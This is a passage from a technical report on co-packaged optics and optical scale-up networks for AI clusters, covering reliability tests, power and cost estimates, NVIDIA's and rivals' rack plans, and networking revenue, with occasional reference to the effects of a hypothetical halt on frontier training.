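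The ring is much smaller, taking up 25 to 225 square micrometres compared with about 12,000 for a Mach-Zehnder modulator. It also needs a lower voltage and so uses less energy. But a temperature change of 2 °C shifts its wavelength by about 0.14 nanometres, and according to Patel and colleagues, it stops working properly after a shift of 0.1 nanometres. Every ring therefore needs a heater and a circuit that constantly corrects its temperature, even as the heat from the neighbouring switch chip varies with traffic. Broadcom used Mach-Zehnder modulators in its early CPO switches. NVIDIA chose rings, and the Quantum-X showed that they could carry 200 gigabits a second in a commercial product, which many in the industry had doubted.

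The laser is usually outside the package, in a removable module at the front of the switch. Lasers fail more often than most other parts, and heat shortens their lives. With an external module, a technician can replace a failed laser without opening the switch. But the light loses power at every connector on the way in, and loses more in the modulator. Each laser has to emit about 280 milliwatts to make up for this, and stronger lasers run hotter and age faster.

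Attaching the fibres is among the hardest steps in manufacturing. The paths that guide light on the photonic chip can be less than a micrometre wide, and each fibre must line up with its path to within a fraction of that width. Much of the alignment is still manual, and each additional fibre increases the risk of spoiling the part.

### TSMC's COUPE

The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC builds NVIDIA's optical engines with a process called Compact Universal Photonic Engine (COUPE). TSMC makes the photonic chip with an old 65-nanometre process, because optical parts do not improve when they shrink. The electronic chip benefits from smaller transistors, so TSMC makes it with a 6- or 7-nanometre process. It then bonds the two chips directly, without the solder bumps that usually connect stacked chips. The shorter connection distorts the signal less, and TSMC says it allows more than 23 times the bandwidth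 in the same area for the same power.

Broadcom is also changing to COUPE. The vertical connections in its earlier engines had electrical capacitance that slowed signals, and Patel and colleagues understand that this design could not exceed 100 gigabits a second per lane. COUPE favours ring modulators over Mach-Zehnder modulators and couples fibres to the top of the chip instead of the edge, so Broadcom has to relearn part of a technology it has been selling since Humboldt. Several start-ups also plan to use COUPE. TSMC does not package photonic chips from other manufacturers, so its packaging customers depend on it for the optics too.

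### Four ways to add bandwidth

The data an optical engine can send is

fibres × wavelengths per fibre × symbols per second × bits per symbol.

Copper offers only the last two factors and the number of wires. In a single fibre, beams of different colours can each carry their own data without disturbing each other.

At the usual spacing of 127 micrometres, about eight fibres fit in a millimetre. Half send and half receive, so with one wavelength per fibre at 200 gigabits a second, they could carry 0.8 terabits a second per millimetre in each direction, if none were needed to bring in laser light. Eight wavelengths per fibre would raise this to 6.4 terabits a second. Closer spacing would also fit more fibres in each millimetre, and the industry is working towards 80 micrometres.

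Two engines show how much the number of wavelengths per fibre matters. The Vesta, from the start-up Nubis, has 36 fibres and uses one wavelength on each. It sends 1.6 terabits a second over 16 lanes of 100 gigabits. The second-generation engine from another start-up, Ayar Labs, has 24 fibres, eight of which carry data out. Each of those eight carries 16 wavelengths at only 32 gigabits a second each, for a total of 4.1 terabits a second.

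NVIDIA's first engines use little of this potential. They carry one wavelength per fibre and use SerDes much like those that drive pluggables. Patel and colleagues calculate that even the newer engine in NVIDIA's Spectrum-X switch provides no more bandwidth per millimetre of chip edge than pluggables do. The present switches therefore save power but do not yet relieve the shortage of space at the edge of the chip.

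That matters less in a switch for the scale-out network than it would beside a GPU. According to *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), scale-up links are limited by bandwidth per millimetre of package edge, while scale-out links, which run for up to 2 kilometres, are limited by how much light they can lose before the signal becomes unreadable.

### The energy budget of a GPU

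Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that carrying a Rubin GPU's 14.4 terabits a second takes 72 watts at 5 picojoules per bit and 288 watts at 20. They consider 20 picojoules per bit too much for a scale-up network because it would reduce the power the GPU has for computing. These figures count traffic in one direction, so a GPU that sends and receives at full speed would account for twice as much.

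*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) estimates the energy used by whole links, including the SerDes, at 200 gigabits a second per lane. The table applies these estimates to the same GPU, with the 20-picojoule case for comparison.

| Link | Energy per bit | Power for 14.4 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper, up to 1 metre | 5 pJ | 72 W |
| CPO with micro-rings | 8 pJ | 115 W |
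| Linear pluggable | 10 pJ | 144 W |
| Pluggable with a processor | 13.5 pJ | 194 W |
| Upper case of Bernadskiy and colleagues | 20 pJ | 288 W |

The upper case is realistic, because Patel and colleagues give 16 to 17 watts for an 800-gigabit-per-second transceiver, or about 20 picojoules per bit for the module alone.

Copper still uses the least power over the distances it can reach. Replacing it with today's CPO would add 43 watts per GPU in each direction but allow a larger domain. For a rack of 72 GPUs sending and receiving at full speed, that comes to 6.2 kilowatts, compared with 31 kilowatts for pluggables at 20 picojoules per bit. CPO thus makes the power draw of an optical scale-up domain practical, though still higher than that of the copper rack.

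Optical links could become more efficient. Kohli and Teissier favour VCSELs, small lasers that produce the signal by switching their own light, without a separate modulator. They expect a complete link to use about 2 picojoules per bit at roughly 100 gigabits a second, and 0.75 with many slower lanes. At 2 picojoules, Rubin's bandwidth would take 29 watts in each direction, less than with copper. But the 2-picojoule figure is an estimate for a design that no one sells yet, based on a measurement of 0.9 picojoules per bit for the optical engine alone.

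### Meta's test of 15 switches

Operators worry more about repairs than about power, because a fault in a co-packaged engine can take a whole switch out of service. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) adds that operators could always treat pluggables as separate from the switch chip, and that CPO ties the two together for the life of the machine. Meta has published the most useful evidence on how often such faults occur.

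Meta tested 15 of Broadcom's Bailly switches in a laboratory. Each has a capacity of 51.2 terabits a second, all of it optical, from eight engines of 6.4 terabits each. Meta's paper covered about a million device-hours, in which no link failed and every transmission error could be corrected. Meta later extended the test to 15 million device-hours and presented the results at a conference in autumn 2025. CPO averaged 2.6 million device-hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable transceivers of a similar type. Across Meta's data centres, the pluggables averaged 550,000. The Bailly's optics also used 65% less power than pluggables, at 5.4 watts per 800 gigabits a second compared with about 15.

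In a cluster with a million 400-gigabit links and a device at each end of every link, these rates would mean 48 to 96 failures a day with pluggables and 18 with CPO. Fewer failures matter a good deal to a company with a large training run, because one broken link can stop thousands of GPUs and send the run back to its last saved state. Kohli and Teissier call training the phase most sensitive to network faults. A server that uses a few dozen GPUs to answer users loses much less when a link breaks. If a halt ended the largest training runs, CPO's reliability would lose part of its value.

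The test counted 15 million device-hours, each of which is one 400-gigabit port running for one hour. A Bailly has 128 of these ports, so it accumulates 128 device-hours every hour. Patel and colleagues calculate that the test lasted about 325 days. An average of 2.6 million hours per failure over 15 million hours implies only about six failures. With so few, the true average could be anywhere between roughly 1.1 and 6.8 million hours. Even the low end of that range is better than the pluggables, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

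The test provides much weaker evidence about the failures that operators fear most, those that a technician cannot repair on site. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said there had been none, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). Such a failure could disable all of a switch's ports at once, so the number of switches matters more than the number of ports. Fifteen switches running for 325 days make about 13 switch-years. Even if one switch in ten failed this way each year, Meta would have had about a 26% chance of seeing none. Patel and colleagues quote a rate of 0.06% for unserviceable failures. One failure in 15 million port-hours is the same annual rate per port, so the figure probably reflects the limit of what the test could detect.

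Laboratory conditions are also easier on optics than those in a data hall, where temperatures vary and technicians bring in dust. The results do not apply directly to NVIDIA's switches, which use ring modulators and run each lane at twice the speed.

Meta has continued testing. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that a second phase of CPO systems had run for more than 50 million device-hours by March 2026, again with fewer failures than pluggables. Alduino said the failure rates had not yet settled. He thinks the industry has largely shown that it can build such systems, and that the open question is whether it should deploy them. Patel and colleagues describe Google as the large cloud company most reluctant to use CPO, because of concerns about reliability.

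### How much a scale-out network saves

Patel and colleagues estimated what CPO would save in a cluster of GB300 NVL72 racks with an InfiniBand scale-out network. The table compares CPO with conventional transceivers in a three-layer network. In the right-hand column, the CPO switches also have enough ports to connect the cluster with two layers.

| Change from three layers with pluggables | CPO, three layers | CPO, two layers |
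|---|---|---|
| Power of transceivers | −84% | −84% |
| Power of switches | +23% | −21% |
| Power of the whole network | −23% | −48% |
| Power of the whole cluster | −2% | −4% |
| Cost of the whole network | −31% | −46% |
| Cost of the whole cluster | −3% | −7% |

The switches use more power in the three-layer case because the optical engines and lasers count as part of them. Some transceivers remain because Patel and colleagues assume that the separate network for storage and users still uses pluggable ones.

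The savings are smaller for the cluster as a whole because the network uses only 9% of its power and accounts for about 15% of its cost. In a three-layer cluster with 200,000 GPUs, all the transceivers would draw 17 of 435 megawatts. Even optics that needed no power would save less than 4% of the cluster's power unless they also removed a layer of switches. The cost estimate is rougher than the power estimate, since 31% of a 15% share would be nearly 5%, not 3%.

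If scale-out CPO stalled and operators had to stay with pluggables, a data centre with a fixed power supply could run about 2 to 4% fewer GPUs. If accelerator performance per watt doubled every two years, chip makers would make up that loss in three to six weeks. Operators could also avoid part of the loss. Linear pluggables would cut the power of the three-layer network by 16%, more than two thirds of what CPO saves there. Part of the saving from a two-layer network comes from having more ports per switch, and NVIDIA also sells a 144-port switch that uses ordinary transceivers.

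The loss would grow if networks used a larger share of the power. Doubling each GPU's scale-out bandwidth, with energy per bit and everything else unchanged, would raise the network's share from 9% to about 17%. CPO would then save 4 to 8% of the cluster's power. In practice, new GPUs also draw more power, so the network's share would rise more slowly.

A stall would do more harm indirectly. Patel and colleagues regard NVIDIA's CPO switches mainly as practice for scale-up networks, where they expect CPO to matter far more. The switches give suppliers a reason to expand and operators experience with repairs. Without them, both would have to start with scale-up CPO, which is more demanding.

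### Quantum-X, Spectrum-X and Lambda's cluster

NVIDIA announced its CPO switches in March 2025. The Quantum-X, for InfiniBand, has 144 ports of 800 gigabits a second and contains four switch chips. Every port connects to all four chips at 200 gigabits a second each, so the box behaves like one large switch. Each chip has 18 optical engines of 1.6 terabits a second, mounted in detachable groups of three. Because the engines are detachable, people who define CPO strictly might call the design near-packaged optics.

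NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet switch combines a 102.4-terabit-per-second chip and 36 optical engines in one package. Each engine carries 3.2 terabits per second, so the chip needs only 32. NVIDIA includes four spares because the engines are soldered in place, much as IBM included spare optical lanes in the Power 775. The larger model combines four of these packages and has 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second.

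TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) reported in July that NVIDIA had begun shipping the Spectrum-X to selected partners and that Broadcom was continuing limited shipments of the Bailly. TrendForce called this the start of mass production, which seems too strong a term for limited shipments. It also said that Meta had finished validating the Bailly for deployment. Broadcom's successor to the Bailly, the Davisson, has twice the capacity.

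Lambda's cluster in Quebec is the first large co-packaged optics cluster announced. It connects more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks through Quantum-X switches. Rojas (2026) reports in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* that it runs production AI workloads. Two layers of 144-port switches can connect 10,368 GPUs (144²/2), and Lambda's planning table lists a cluster of exactly this size, with 216 switches.

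Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reports how Lambda compared CPO with conventional optics at three scales, from a rack to a pod of many racks. CPO had the same throughput, with latency 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across a pod, and its optics ran at a median of 36 °C instead of 51 °C. NVIDIA also advertises up to 15 times higher reliability, several times the advantage that Meta measured on Broadcom's switches, but the announcement includes no failure counts to support this.

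With equal throughput, Lambda's main gains are lower power use and perhaps fewer interruptions. According to its table, a cluster of 10,368 GPUs would save 658 kilowatts, enough to run 470 more GPUs, or 4.5%. That assumes each extra GPU needs only 1.4 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues' cluster draws about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU once everything else is included. At that rate, the saving would be 2.9%, which is within their range.

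Some of the power saving may not come from the optics. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* gives 7.0 kilowatts for a standard switch with its transceivers and 3.95 kilowatts for the CPO version. The difference is 21 watts per port, which is more than the 16 or 17 watts a whole 800-gigabit transceiver uses. Liquid cooling, which reduces the need for fans, may explain the rest.

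### Shortages of engines, photonics and packaging

In January 2026, Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA to ship 10,000 to 15,000 CPO switches during the year. A two-layer network like Lambda's needs one Quantum-X switch for every 48 GPUs, so these shipments could serve 480,000 to 720,000 GPUs. For comparison, Meta alone planned to have 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025.

Supply may now limit growth as much as customers' doubts do. TrendForce names three bottlenecks. Only a few suppliers can make optical engines with acceptable yields. Silicon photonics factories cannot expand quickly to meet new orders. CPO also needs the same advanced packaging that AI chips already compete for. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) also lists the supply of lasers and field-serviceable fibre connectors as bottlenecks.

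High yield is harder to achieve as a package gets larger. The Spectrum-X package measures 110 by 110 millimetres, more than twice the area of a Blackwell GPU's package. If each of its 36 engines had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only 70% of packages would have all 36 working. Nearly all would have the 32 they need, but some would start with fewer spares.

A halt on frontier training would ease the packaging bottleneck, because fewer orders for AI chips would free capacity, some of which CPO could use. But it would discourage investment by photonics factories and laser makers, which have to invest years ahead in the expectation of large orders. TrendForce expects volumes to rise in 2027 and 2028 and CPO to reach about 35% of AI data centres by around 2030. Suppliers that invest based on such forecasts are relying on continued demand from AI clusters, mostly for scale-up networks, which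 no one has yet built with CPO.

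## 2026 to 2028: plans for optical scale-up domains

NVIDIA plans to build its first optical scale-up network for Rubin Ultra, the successor to its Rubin GPU. In March 2026 it announced a system that joins 576 of these GPUs across eight racks, and said that Feynman, the next generation, would reach 1,152. In July SemiAnalysis reported that the 576-GPU system would probably arrive late or sell only in small numbers.

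| System | GPUs in one domain | Links | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Copper | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 72 | Copper | Planned for 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | Copper | Delayed to 2028 according to SemiAnalysis, which NVIDIA denies |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | Copper within racks, optics between them | Late or low volume according to SemiAnalysis |
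| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | Optics between racks, disputed within them | Planned, with Feynman due in 2028 |

### NVLink 6

NVLink 6, the version for Rubin, sends data in both directions at once over each of a GPU's 72 cables, whereas Blackwell used 36 cables for each direction. This doubles each GPU's bandwidth to 14,400 gigabits a second in each direction, while the spine still has about 5,000 cables.

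The voltage on such a wire is the sum of two signals. Each chip generates one of them, so it can subtract that signal from the total to read the other. The subtraction has to be precise because the incoming signal has lost most of its strength on the way and is much weaker than the chip's own. Reflections from connectors make the subtraction harder.

The switch chips did not gain ports in the same way. Each can handle 144 of the two-way lanes, so a rack needs 36 chips instead of Blackwell's 18, and every GPU has two lanes to each chip. The number of GPUs joined by one layer of switches could double once more, to 144, if every GPU ran a single lane to each of 72 chips. NVIDIA designed the NVL144 this way.

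Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Rubin generated $20 billion of sales in its first quarter. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin has up to four times Blackwell's training performance and ten times its inference performance per watt, without a larger scale-up domain.

### From one rack to eight

For the NVL576, NVIDIA adds a second layer of switches to connect eight racks of 72 GPUs. Copper still links the GPUs to the switches in their own rack, and optics link those switches to the upper layer. NVIDIA has built a working prototype, Polyphe, from older GB200 GPUs. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia*, SemiAnalysis' account of the March announcements, that Polyphe uses pluggable transceivers. They think CPO is much more likely for the product, though NVIDIA has spoken only of "direct optical connections".

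The second layer requires many more switch chips and optical engines. Eight separate racks need 288 switch chips in total. If the upper layer preserved each GPU's full bandwidth, the NVL576 would need 864, because half the ports on every lower switch would have to connect to the upper layer. It would also need far more optics than any scale-out network. Lambda's cluster has one Quantum-X switch for every 48 GPUs, or 1.5 optical engines per GPU. The NVL576 would need 18 engines of the same capacity per GPU, nine at each end of the optical links. Analysts expected NVIDIA to ship 10,000 to 15,000 CPO switches in 2026. If all of them were Quantum-X models, their engines would be enough for only 70 to 100 NVL576 systems.

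Kohli and Teissier estimate that CPO uses 8 picojoules per bit. At that level, the optical layer would use about 17 kilowatts per rack with every GPU sending and receiving at full speed, compared with 28 kilowatts for conventional pluggables. The NVL576 would have the equivalent of about 41,000 of the 400-gigabit ports that Meta tested on Broadcom's switches. Even at the low failure rate Meta measured, one would fail every two and a half days, so NVIDIA would have to design the network to keep running when a port fails.

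All these figures assume full bandwidth between racks. With a quarter of that bandwidth, as in the simulation by Thürmer and colleagues, the system would need only a quarter of the optics, but training could suffer if much of the expert traffic crossed between racks.

The NVL1152 follows the same plan with eight racks of 144 Feynman GPUs. Sources disagree on whether it will also use optics inside the racks. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told financial analysts that it would be "all CPO", but NVIDIA mentions optics only between racks in its technical description. Patel and colleagues expect copper inside the racks because CPO is still harder to manufacture, more expensive and less reliable. Counterpoint Research expects Feynman to launch in 2028 and to replace copper backplanes with optics.

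The bandwidth target gives some support to the optical version. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) gives a target of more than 1 petabyte a second per rack, or about 7 terabytes a second for each of 144 GPUs, nearly twice Rubin's 3.6. NVIDIA has already gained bandwidth by sending data both ways on one wire, and Patel and colleagues say it cannot yet double the speed of its electrical lanes again. To reach the target, it would have to fit many more copper lanes or move to optics. But Patel and colleagues warn that a system this far off is likely to change.

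### Two systems called NVL576

The name "NVL576" has had two meanings. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA GTC 2025 Unveils Revolutionary Chips, Systems, and Optical Networking* (2025) uses it for a single rack. The rack was to have 144 GPU packages, each containing four pieces of silicon called dies. NVIDIA had begun to count dies instead of packages, a change SemiAnalysis complained about at the time, so the total was 576. By the same rule, the 72-package Vera Rubin rack became the "NVL144".

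NVIDIA has since gone back to counting packages. The Vera Rubin rack is now the NVL72, the 144-package rack is the NVL144, and NVL576 means eight racks with 576 packages. Forecasts from 2025 about the NVL576 are therefore about a copper rack with 144 packages, a quarter as many as the system that now has that name.

NVIDIA also changed the rack itself, which it calls Kyber. Lockwood saw a prototype with four groups of 18 blades in 2025 and another with two groups in 2026. The total is still 144 GPU packages because each blade now holds four instead of two. Schilling reports in *Probleme beim Packaging* that NVIDIA dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra because of packaging problems. The remaining version has two dies and roughly half the performance, so an NVL144 rack will have 288 dies instead of 576.

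### The Kyber delay

In March 2026 NVIDIA chose copper for the Kyber rack, although some analysts had expected CPO inside it, and announced optics only for the NVL576. Patel and colleagues expected the NVL576 to be a low-volume test before Feynman. On 6 July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, and that problems with CPO would probably delay the NVL576 or keep it to small volumes. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the Kyber delay to one circuit board, the midplane.

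The midplane sits between the GPU blades and the switch blades, and both plug straight into it. With the current kind of cable spine, 144 GPUs would need 10,368 cables, twice as many as an NVL72 uses. Replacing the cables with a board makes assembly faster but puts thousands of high-speed connections into one part. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the board has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, and copper lines no more than 25 micrometres wide.

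NVIDIA's fallback was to place two 72-GPU racks back to back and link them with copper. It cancelled the plan after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of running it. The companies evidently did not want a 144-GPU domain enough to accept those drawbacks.

NVIDIA denied the delay. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan said the delay was unlikely to change the company's chip plans. SemiAnalysis itself expected NVIDIA to make up for the missing systems by selling many more 72-GPU racks.

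If SemiAnalysis is right, scale-up domains stopped growing while demand for AI hardware was the strongest so far. NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, 103% more than a year earlier. A lack of customers therefore cannot explain such a delay, and more orders would not necessarily have shortened it. The expected switch to 72-GPU racks also suggests that most buyers will take more accelerators in domains of the current size if larger ones are unavailable.

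### Rival systems and open standards

NVIDIA's competitors are close to its present domain size, and some are well beyond it. AMD designed its Helios rack, announced for 2026, to join 72 GPUs over copper for both training and inference. Amazon's Trainium3 system, introduced in December 2025, links 144 chips, also over copper and for both uses. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, cite both systems as evidence that competitors are catching up with NVIDIA's racks.

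Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which went on sale in 2025, connects 384 accelerators using only optical links, with pluggable transceivers. Huawei has used it to serve DeepSeek R1. Bernadskiy and colleagues present it as a case where the buyer cares more about a large domain than about power. A large optical domain is therefore possible without CPO if someone will pay for the electricity.

Google's eighth-generation TPUs, from 2026, use different networks for training and inference. The training version, the 8t, keeps the three-dimensional torus of the TPU v4. The inference version, the 8i, uses a network called Boardfly, which has far fewer hops between distant chips. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message between the two farthest chips takes 16 hops, and each hop adds delay that a waiting user notices. Both networks combine copper with optical links. SemiAnalysis listed the 8i and AMD's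 planned MI500X among the systems that could overtake Rubin Ultra in domain size while Kyber is late. Google therefore has a reason to develop large domains for inference alone.

Two open standards would let companies combine accelerators and switches from different suppliers. UALink, which AMD and others support, published a specification in 2025 for domains of up to 1,024 accelerators with lanes of 200 gigabits a second. ESUN adapts Ethernet to scale-up networks. It began in October 2025 at the Open Compute Project, an industry group for shared hardware designs, and NVIDIA also takes part. Both standards cover training and inference, and both can run over copper or fibre. They could make scale-up switches cheaper by increasing competition, but they do not solve the manufacturing problems of CPO.

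### Lightmatter's forecast for training

In October 2025, Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter calculated that optical domains could speed up training 2.7-fold, the largest published estimate. They also advertise eight times the "scale-up capability", which is the product of 3.6 times as many GPU packages in the domain (512 against 144) and 2.2 times the bandwidth per package (32,000 gigabits a second against 14,400).

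The slower system matches NVIDIA's plan for the NVL144 in size and bandwidth. The faster one is further from any product. It needs a switch with 512 ports and 200 terabits a second of capacity, about twice the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. It also relies on Lightmatter's estimate that its own optics would use 4.3 picojoules per bit, compared with 12 for conventional CPO. At 32,000 gigabits a second, the optics would draw 138 watts per GPU in each direction, compared with 384 for conventional CPO.

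Their results for several versions of the model separate the effect of domain size from the effect of bandwidth. The first two columns of results show how many times as long training took on the slower system. The last column is the ratio of the first two, which gives the effect of increasing the domain from 144 to 512 packages at 14,400 gigabits a second.

| Experts per layer | Used by each token | Slower links, equal domains | Slower links, smaller domain | Effect of domain size |
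|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 256 | 8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

This last column is the closest thing available to a forecast of how much faster an NVL576 would train a model than an NVL144. The speedup ranges from almost none to twofold, depending on how many experts the model has and how many each token uses. The 256-expert model is the more realistic of the two, since DeepSeek-V3 has the same number of experts and uses the same number per token.

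But the study's setup favours a domain of 512 GPUs. Bernadskiy and colleagues used tensor parallelism over groups of 16 GPUs and placed eight experts in each group. The full set of 256 experts occupies 32 groups, or exactly 512 GPUs, so all the expert traffic fits inside the optical domain. The copper domain holds at most nine groups with 72 experts, so if tokens use all experts equally, about 72% of that traffic has to travel outside it over Ethernet.

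An engineer with the smaller domain could divide the work differently, putting 32 experts in each group so that a full set would occupy only 128 GPUs and fit inside the domain of 144. Each GPU would then store four times as many expert parameters, about 4.5 billion. Even at the upper end of the range that Avesani and colleagues give for training, these would take about 90 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a B200. The GPUs would also have to exchange more gradient data between domains. Bernadskiy and colleagues kept the division of work fixed, and the copper system might have done considerably better without that restriction.

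They also calculated communication times from a fixed delay and a bandwidth, without congestion. When Zhu and colleagues tested a model of this kind against a real server with eight H200 GPUs, it underestimated the time for a large all-reduce by 39%. Congestion would probably slow the copper system more, because so much of its traffic crosses Ethernet. The two weaknesses therefore bias the result in opposite directions, and a figure of about two for domain size could be too high or too low.

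### A simulation of serving

Zhu and colleagues also ran their own simulations of CPO. Their simulator tracks individual packets through the network and accounts for congestion, transmission errors and the time needed to correct them. The team works at Chinese universities and two AI companies, one of which, MetaX, makes accelerators, and none of them works for an optics supplier.

One paper compared two ways to connect 1,024 GB200 GPUs that answer requests with a million tokens of input. The ordinary network provided 7,200 gigabits a second per GPU. It used passive copper up to 2 metres, cables with extra electronics up to 5 metres and fibre beyond that. The co-packaged optics (CPO) network used optics everywhere. Its fastest version had 128 channels of 800 gigabits a second, which gave it 14 times the bandwidth of the ordinary network.

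| Model | Change in time per output token with the fastest CPO |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | −9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.5% |

The extra bandwidth sped up the large exchanges during prompt processing, making GLM-5.2's 3.6 to 25 times as fast. But computing takes up most of that phase, so the time to the first token fell by only 0.4% to 7.6% across the three models. During token generation, the messages were too small to benefit much. Some of Qwen's contain only 512 bytes, and converting the signal to light and back took more time than the faster link saved.

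When one bit in a thousand arrived wrong before correction, recovering from the errors used up nearly all the throughput gain from CPO. Total throughput rose by only 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 4% for GLM-5.2, and fell by 12% for Qwen.

These effects are small compared with the simulator's own errors. Its timings differed from measurements by an average of 18% on H200 servers and 10% on MetaX's hardware, though by less than 2% on an NVL72. Zhu and colleagues found that random timing errors of 10% did not change how the CPO designs ranked. Even so, it is uncertain whether the smaller changes are speedups or slowdowns, and it is safer to conclude that 14 times the bandwidth does not come close to doubling serving speed.

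The result does not contradict Lightmatter's, because the largest gain in that study came mainly from a larger domain, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave both networks the same 1,024 GPUs. They found that the number of channels matters more than the speed of each one, so a designer of optical networks for inference has reason to add channels before making them faster. With 64 or 128 channels per GPU, they could connect the GPUs more directly and avoid congested paths, and for GLM-5.2 the exchanges between experts became up to 1.4 times as fast during generation.

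### Where a larger domain stops helping

For MoE models, the number and size of the experts set a rough limit on the useful size of a domain.

The table extends the earlier example of serving DeepSeek R1, with 640 gigabytes of expert parameters spread over the GPUs and 30 gigabytes of other parameters that every GPU reads. The last column adds a hypothetical model with ten times the expert parameters and enough experts to spread over 576 GPUs. Both cases assume a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second and leave out communication.

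| GPUs sharing the experts | Reading time, R1 | Reading time, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.8 ms | Does not fit |
| 72 | 4.9 ms | 14.9 ms |
| 256 | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms |
| 576 | 4.1 ms | 5.1 ms |

For a model the size of R1, 72 GPUs are close to enough. Going from 8 GPUs to 72 cuts R1's reading time by nearly two thirds, and going from 72 to 256 saves another 16%. Beyond 256, the experts can't be spread any further because each GPU already has only one. A second layer of switches would also delay each of the roughly 120 exchanges per step, which could cancel the saving.

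The larger model, by contrast, runs almost three times as fast on 576 GPUs as on 72, at least in reading its parameters. Long contexts and many users have a similar effect, as in the simulation by Thürmer and colleagues, because the key-value caches also need memory.

Training a model can use a larger domain than serving it, because training needs more memory and engineers often combine tensor and expert parallelism, which multiplies the number of GPUs that exchange data constantly. In Lightmatter's study, that number was 512 for a model with 4.7 trillion parameters. A domain of 1,152 would add little for that model, since the expert traffic already stays within those 512 GPUs. Adding experts would raise the useful domain size, but Bernadskiy and colleagues cite experiments on Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE in which the benefit diminished beyond 256 experts.

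No one has measured any of this on a real domain of more than 72 NVIDIA GPUs, and the thresholds would change with the model and the software. Copper racks already serve models like R1 well. The thresholds suggest that the optical NVL576 and NVL1152 systems would mainly help companies that train very large MoE models or serve models several times larger than R1 to many users with long contexts.

NVIDIA puts more emphasis on serving models than on training them. In October 2025 it said it had built Kyber to meet growing inference demand, and its March 2026 plan is mostly about AI agents, though the plan also lists training among the uses of its racks. A halt on frontier training would immediately remove the customers who buy for that purpose. Customers who serve large models could keep running the ones they already had, but without larger models to come, they would have less reason to move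 beyond 72 GPUs.

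## Who pays for these interconnects at the end of 2026

AI customers pay for nearly all the scale-up interconnect and co-packaged optics (CPO) on the market, and probably for more than half of the newest Ethernet chips and optical modules. The share that goes to frontier training is far less certain because suppliers do not report it, but a rough estimate is 12% to 42% of AI spending. Ordinary cloud traffic could sustain several of the underlying technologies at a slower pace, but rack-scale domains depend on AI customers of some kind.

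### NVIDIA's networking revenue

NVIDIA's networking revenue includes sales of NVLink switches, InfiniBand and Ethernet. In the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported networking revenue of $14.8 billion, up 199% from a year earlier. Revenue from its data centre processors grew 77% to $60.4 billion. Customers spent about 25 cents on networking for every dollar they spent on these processors, up from 15 cents a year earlier.

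| Quarter ending | Data centre revenue | Networking revenue | Networking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $39 billion | $5.0 billion | 13% |
| October 2025 | $51 billion | $8.2 billion | 16% |
| January 2026 | $62 billion | $11.0 billion | 18% |
| April 2026 | $75 billion | $14.8 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | $89 billion | $17.5 billion | 20% |
| October 2026 | $108 billion | about $21 billion | 20% (assumed) |

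The figures for October 2025 come from Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Those for April 2025 and January 2026 follow from NVIDIA's growth rates. For July 2026, FactSet's transcript *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) gives networking growth of 18% over the previous quarter. The last row assumes that networking kept its share.

NVLink was a large part of this growth. Constellation Research reports that NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, credited NVLink in the GB200 and GB300 systems for the 162% rise in the quarter to October 2025. The other networks grew too. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* reports that Ethernet connected about as many GPUs as InfiniBand, and FactSet's transcript puts Spectrum-X Ethernet's annual growth at 2.6-fold by July 2026. None of these sources gives a dollar figure for NVLink.

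All networking makes up 20% of NVIDIA's data centre revenue, so NVLink sales must account for a smaller share. Feng and colleagues' estimate that the scale-up network accounts for 30% of a rack's price is therefore a poor guide to what NVIDIA books as NVLink sales. But customers also pay for the NVLink circuits on each GPU as part of the GPU's price, so networking revenue leaves out some of what customers spend on the interconnect.

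### Broadcom and the optics makers

Broadcom's AI business consists of custom accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, and networking parts. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter to early August, 73% of it from accelerators. That leaves about $4.5 billion for networking, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Total AI revenue was $10.8 billion in the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

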